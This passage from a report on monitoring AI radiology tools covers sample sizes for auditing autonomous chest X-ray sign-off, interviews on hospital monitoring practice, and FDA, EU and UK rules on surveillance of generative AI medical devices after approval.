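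Doctors order follow-up scans mainly for patients who have symptoms or worrying results, so these patients don't represent everyone. A clot on a later scan may also have formed after the first scan. Follow-up therefore helps find individual errors for review but gives a poor estimate of the error rate. The most practical way to estimate that rate is to have radiologists read randomly chosen cases without seeing the draft. A hospital could add blind second readings for conditions where a miss is most dangerous.

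### Normal X-rays that no radiologist reads

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proposal to let AI sign off normal chest X-rays in the UK without a human reader. Radiologists would report the rest, and a clinician could ask for a radiologist's opinion on any X-ray. The change could speed up reporting in the UK, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays wait more than 30 days for a report. UK rules currently require a human to sign the report, so the proposal would need a change in the law.

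Under this arrangement, a hospital would lose much of the evidence that monitors now use. It would have no radiologist's report for a language model to read, and no edits or disagreements to count. Nash and colleagues note that the usual discrepancy audits would no longer be possible. They also expect incident reports to be insufficient, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

One proposal is for radiologists to read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has reported as normal. The audit would have to be large to detect a small fall in sensitivity. In studies cited with the proposal, AI achieved sensitivities above 99% with specificities of 28% to 67%. Suppose 400 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the AI has 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity. It would report 304 X-rays as normal, of which four would be abnormal. If sensitivity fell to 98%, it would miss eight abnormal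 X-rays instead of four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, radiologists would need to audit about 750 of the X-rays reported as normal, even if the original error rate were known exactly. A department that took 50,000 chest X-rays a year and audited 5% of the AI's normal reports would need a full year to reach that number.

The auditors would also need a shared definition of "normal". Nash and colleagues report that studies differ on whether minor or long-standing changes count as normal. Without a shared definition, a change of auditor could look like drift.

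Placing the audited X-rays unmarked in radiologists' ordinary worklists would keep the readings blind. It could also address another concern that Nash and colleagues raise, that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

A group of second models doesn't need a report, so it could still check every X-ray. In the haemorrhage study, however, all five networks also missed 117 of the bleeds that the detector missed. A radiologist reading those scans might have found the bleeds. If an AI signed off an X-ray with a similarly faint abnormality, only the random audit or the patient's later illness would reveal the error.

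## Monitoring practice in hospitals and the rules that apply

Random audits and blind second readings need staff time, which many radiology departments have not set aside. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June 2024, six in the United States and ten in Europe. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI tool, largely because many of their projects were still in early validation.

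The researchers contacted 36 radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it. Three declined and 17 didn't reply. Even if the sample had been random, a result of six out of 16 would mean that anywhere from 15% to 65% of radiologists could be monitoring their tools. The sample probably over-represented people who take monitoring seriously, so the share among all radiologists may have been lower. That share may have risen since 2024, as more tools moved from validation into routine use.

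Chow and colleagues also cite a larger 2022 survey, in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. The question covered only one monitoring method, so some of these respondents may have used another.

### How radiologists check their tools

The most common method described in the interviews was manually comparing the AI's results on past cases with the radiologists' reports. Interviewees had mostly done this in evaluations before deployment. One department made the comparison easier by having radiologists add a structured code to each chest X-ray report. Only one interviewee described using software to extract diagnoses from reports. Others doubted that such software was reliable enough, and one pointed out that a department using it would have two uncertain tools instead of one.

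Several departments let radiologists flag interesting or incorrect cases through a folder in the image viewer, a QR code that opened a form, or a secure upload to the supplier. Two interviewees sent surveys to staff and patients. For tools that measure anatomy, a professional corrected the measurements and the department discussed the corrections at governance meetings.

Flagging takes little effort but gives a poor estimate of the error rate. One interviewee said of agree-or-disagree buttons, "that's not monitoring, that's alert reporting", because some people click and others don't, and they click more often on errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and radiologists record 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct results. The department would collect 30 disagreements and 95 agreements, an apparent error rate of 24% when the true rate is 5%. If radiologists then grew tired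 of clicking on errors, the apparent rate would fall even if the tool had not changed.

Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist did the monitoring work unpaid, with no recognised hours for it. Patient ethnicity was often missing from image records, which makes it hard to compare errors between groups. Privacy reviews delayed data sharing with suppliers, and some suppliers offered no help. One interviewee said they received no suggestions for monitoring and had no way to send feedback. Nobody had defined an "AI adverse event", so staff didn't know which errors to report or to whom.

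Professional guidance rarely covers these practical details. Chow and colleagues describe a joint statement in which several international radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring and set yearly re-evaluation as the minimum. The American College of Radiology has launched a registry, Assess-AI, to monitor how imaging tools perform across the country. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists runs a voluntary registry of where hospitals use AI, but at the time of the study it did not record how well the tools worked.

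The interviews show which monitoring methods radiologists use and what obstacles they face, but not whether any method would have detected a failing tool. They also predate the spread of AI report drafting. Interviewees listed tools for tasks such as reading mammograms, finding lung nodules and detecting strokes, and none was described as a generative VLM.

### What public device records leave out

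The figure quoted earlier, that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a surveillance plan, almost certainly comes from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. They read the public approval documents of 692 devices and found that 9.0% included a prospective study for surveillance after marketing. This finding is narrower than the figure as usually quoted, because a manufacturer can monitor a product without a formal study, and the public summary may not mention its plans. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many manufacturers monitor their products, though it is good evidence of poor disclosure.

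Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of them.

| Evidence linked to the device | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

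Patient-centred outcomes here are results such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde calls the lack of such evidence a "profound validation gap". The gap is real, but its size depends on what each device is for, since few people would demand a mortality trial for software that sharpens an MRI scan. The search could also have missed papers that don't name the product and trials in other countries' registries, and it would not find a hospital's unpublished checks.

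Incident records can make software look safer than it is. In the November 2026 press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the company says it has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported. If 1% of those studies had shown an urgent finding and the software had missed 5% of those findings, it would have missed 8,000. Radiologists would have caught many of these, and staff would probably have recorded most of the rest as the radiologist's error, since the radiologist signs the report.

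### Report-drafting products in the United States

At least three companies have received an FDA breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports. Cognita, owned by the practice Radiology Partners, received one in March 2026 for Cognita CXR. Cognita's parent, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes the product as a generative VLM for chest X-rays. Aidoc announced a designation for First Read in June, and Harrison.ai followed in November.

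Designation comes before clearance and doesn't replace it. It gives a company more frequent contact with the FDA, flexible trial designs where appropriate, and prioritised review. Palmer reports that companies cannot sell drafting tools until the FDA authorises them, and that the agency usually doesn't explain why a product qualified. Nearly 1,300 products have received the designation. According to Harrison.ai's release, 16% of designated products have been authorised. That share will probably rise because some designations are recent.

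A designation can also cover only part of what a product does. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool meant to draft text on more than 100 findings. According to Palmer, the designation applies to its use for four life-threatening findings.

These tools are hard to approve in large part because they check for so many findings. If software checks for 100 findings with a specificity of 99% for each, and its errors are independent, 63% of normal X-rays will get at least one false finding. Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts that to about 10%. Testing each finding separately would require enough positive cases of each, and Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that this would be "infeasible".

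No such drafting product appears to be on the American market. Some time after August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of them generative. The consultancy Innolitics seems to disagree. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025, as containing a language-model function. The two accounts may differ only in definition, because Innolitics also says that UpDoc's conversation runs on top of a fixed protocol. UpDoc follows up patients between visits and does not read images.

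Not every product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, writes reports. Imaging Technology News reported in September 2026 that the FDA had cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which uses such a model to detect and mark suspected abnormalities.

Lists of authorised products omit some tools that hospitals use, such as Northwestern's own drafting model or those that practices run in research studies.

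### American rules in force

The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images, so a VLM that interprets X-rays for diagnosis would normally count as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices are in Class II, for moderate risk. Their manufacturers usually show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through *de novo* classification.

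Under this system, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally have to file a new submission for a significant change. Since 2022, the law has allowed an exception for manufacturers with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

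A company that expects to retrain its pneumothorax detector on images from new scanners could specify the training data, a test set and a minimum sensitivity in its plan. It could then release a retrained version to hospitals only if that version passed. This works well for changes that the company controls and can foresee. Planning is harder when an outside supplier replaces the language model inside a product, because nobody can describe the replacement in advance. The plan could at least specify the tests that any replacement would have to pass.

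Change plans do not address a model that stays the same while its patients change. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new verification after release when the design changes, but performance can drift without a design change. Manufacturers must handle complaints and report adverse events. Under Section 522 of the device law, the FDA can also order the manufacturer of a marketed device to collect and analyse data (Paragon Health Institute, 2025). Such orders apply to particular products and do not create a routine duty to measure accuracy at every hospital.

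Congress ordered the FDA to report on any new powers it would need to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. It set the deadline at 90 days after the agency's 2026 budget became law.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The comment period closed on October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took several years to appear.

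The paper sorts software functions by risk, based on how independently they act and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from offering information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics lists some of the paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, although both only provide information. A system that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be lower risk than one that independently started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

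A report-drafting VLM is difficult to place on these scales. The radiologist signs the report, so the software doesn't act alone, but a draft that recommends an urgent scan steers someone towards action. The same draft might omit an old healed fracture, which matters little, or a collapsed lung. A system that signed off normal X-rays without a human reader, as in the UK proposal described earlier, would be near the top of both scales.

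The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the two measures in its comment to the FDA but objected that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to rate a product on either. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples, and warned that sharp category boundaries would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. Covington objects that the paper doesn't specify how much testing or monitoring each level of risk would require. Both criticisms are fair, but Covington's matters more to hospitals, because a risk score affects patients only when it determines what someone has to check.

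Before approval, a manufacturer would benchmark the product and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could do this through a study of stored patient data, a shadow deployment, sessions with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. The FDA's news release compares this process to how physicians are trained and evaluated. As quoted by Innolitics, the paper requires tests of the final product as configured for use, not just the foundation model. That requirement is sensible, given how much changing the prompt can alter a VLM's answers.

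### Re-benchmarking, sampled review and drift monitoring

The paper discusses three ways to monitor a product after approval, each of which detects different problems. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises them.

| Method | What the monitor compares | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
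| Re-benchmarking | Answers to a fixed test, now and at approval | An update to the model; altered prompts or software | New scanners; different patients |
| Sampled clinician review | Live outputs with clinicians' own judgement | Frequent errors, whatever their cause | Rare errors, if the sample is small |
| Drift monitoring | Recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones | New scanners; different patients | A revised diagnostic definition |

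Re-benchmarking suits supplier updates because reviewers can compare the old and new versions on the same test cases. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 880. If the two results came from separate sets of patients, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the same cases, the new version might fail 30 that the old one got right and fix 10 that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about 2 of 1,000 tests.

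The same feature prevents re-benchmarking from detecting changes in the hospital. A frozen model will get about the same score on the same test images every year, even if the department has replaced all its scanners. The steady score would hide any decline in performance on current patients. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper lists further weaknesses of public benchmarks: test data leaking into training data, tests that have become too easy, and cases that don't represent real patients. A private test set, with some new local cases added each year, would reduce these problems. Reviewers should score the new cases separately to preserve the case-by-case comparison.

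Re-benchmarking can trigger action only if someone has decided in advance what score counts as failure. Lenz notes that the paper doesn't discuss how manufacturers should define the requirements that such limits would be based on. This may be the hardest part of the scheme for a model that drafts free text.

The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring, and the paper allows a language model to act as a judge if it is independent. Innolitics favours this and suggests that people label 1,000 reports to train a judge that then replaces them. Human checks would still be essential, because a second model can share the errors of the model it judges, as the study of brain haemorrhage showed. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA-funded contract to develop juries, or groups of language models, that evaluate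 generated radiology reports across one million examinations. Cognita also makes one of the products that such a jury might judge. The work could still be useful, but another group should test the jury before regulators rely on it.

### Updates to the underlying model

According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to a product, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes made by a foundation model's supplier. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. In a document sent to the FDA in 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes by a cloud provider. A nightly test is practical if software can score the answers, but a hospital could use the altered model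 for up to a day before the test is run.

Another proposal is a voluntary master file, through which the foundation model's developer would give the FDA confidential information. The file might cover the model's design, training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to it with the developer's permission. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to demonstrate its own product's safety (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The weakness of a voluntary system is that a general AI company may earn little from medical customers and have little reason to disclose its training data, a problem the FDA acknowledges in its question.

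### Evidence before approval or after it

In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its approach. The paper's most consequential question is whether the agency should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once it is in use.

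Innolitics argues most forcefully for accepting less study before approval in exchange for monitoring afterward. It says a study before approval covers one version of the product and one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the versions and patients that matter and can catch failures that no one predicted. Innolitics helps companies through FDA review, so it would benefit from an easier route to market. Its argument is still partly right, because a study before approval would probably not have revealed the renamed scan series that stopped one of Mayo Clinic's algorithms.

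The argument is weaker for rare findings, because a company can select positive cases for a study before approval, while random monitoring finds them only as often as they occur. If a company tests its product on 50 patients with a condition and measures 90% sensitivity, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. With 200 such patients, it would be about four. At 2% prevalence, clinicians would have to review about 7,500 randomly chosen scans after launch to find the other 150 cases. Thirty hospitals could review 250 scans each, but someone would have to organise and pay for the work. If the true sensitivity was 82%, the product would meanwhile miss 160 more patients in every 100,000 scanned than the company's estimate implied, although radiologists would catch some of them.

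Past practice is another reason for doubt. Lenz observes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after marketing to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. The FDA may also need new legal powers for monitoring. Without them, it could relax its requirements before approval and be unable to enforce the monitoring meant to compensate. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive expects the agency to rely heavily on companies for updates.

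It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Healthcare Dive describes more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request in 2025 about measuring how AI devices perform in practice. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' responsibility, and device companies opposed new requirements. Professional and trade bodies had already disagreed about the FDA's powers. In Al-Faruque (2025), *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, the device lobby AdvaMed considers the existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants the approval routes updated. The magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association sees gaps in monitoring after deployment.

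People can support monitoring without accepting weaker evidence before a product is marketed. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2024, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called for strong monitoring after marketing, according to the FDA's summary. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that suppliers don't always keep their products working well.

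In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA exempts some digital health companies from authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. The pilot may show whether companies deliver the promised data, but regulators can learn little from a therapy service about a model's rare misses on X-rays.

The trade looks reasonable for a drafting tool only if a radiologist still examines every image, the number of cases to be reviewed is fixed before launch, and approval lapses if the reviews don't happen. It is much harder to justify for software that reports X-rays without a radiologist, because monitoring would then be the main protection, and the interviews give little reason to assume that hospitals are ready to provide it.

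### European and British duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has applied since May 2021, places a broader duty on manufacturers than American law does. Article 83 requires them to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. Software that informs diagnosis is in Class IIa or higher, so its manufacturer must also write a periodic safety report, at least every two years for Class IIa and every year for the higher classes. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. For an imaging tool, a rise in missed findings might qualify, but it can be detected only if missed findings are counted.

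Hospitals that build their own models have separate duties under Article 5(5), which exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation. Among other conditions, the institution must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, review experience from clinical use, and correct problems. A European hospital that built a drafting model as Northwestern did would therefore have a legal duty to monitor it in use.

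The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) will add duties for medical AI that needs an outside body's approval. Article 26, the most important part for hospitals, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2, 2028.

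In Great Britain, new surveillance rules for medical devices took effect on June 16, 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, look for trends and report serious incidents to the MHRA on a timetable close to the EU's. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and manage the risks while the software is in use. The standard does not prescribe a method for measuring an AI tool's accuracy.

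### Who must monitor, report and stop a system

The table compares the main duties for a commercial imaging tool.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's monitoring | Complaints and adverse events; further studies if the FDA orders them | Active collection of performance and safety data | Active collection under a surveillance plan |
| Manufacturer's deadline for serious incidents | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
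| Hospital's duties | Report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days | National rules now; monitoring and suspension under the AI Act later | Clinical risk management in the NHS in England; clinicians are asked to report incidents |
| Who can force a product off the market | FDA | National authorities | MHRA |

In all three places, a hospital can stop using a tool at any time, and can usually do so before a regulator could act. The reporting deadlines start only once someone suspects that the device contributed to harm. For a missed finding, that may be months after the scan, when the patient returns with a larger tumour and a radiologist rechecks the old image.

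Manufacturers have the strongest duty to monitor but often lack the data, because hospitals hold the images and reports they need and privacy rules can delay or prevent access. Hospitals have few explicit obligations to measure how accurate a tool remains, apart from future duties under the AI Act. The foundation model's supplier may change the model without knowing which medical products depend on it. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers.

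Most of Chow and colleagues' interviewees wanted manufacturers and hospitals to share responsibility. One objected to letting suppliers "mark their own homework". Two thought hospitals should receive payment or a discount for providing performance data, which seems fair when a radiologist's unpaid reviews help a company meet its legal duties.

Until the rules settle these questions, hospitals can best settle them in the purchase contract. The contract can require notice before any change to the model, let the hospital keep a fixed version while it runs its own tests, and state who pays for the reviews. Before the first case, the hospital also needs to decide which results would justify switching the tool off and name someone with the authority to do it.
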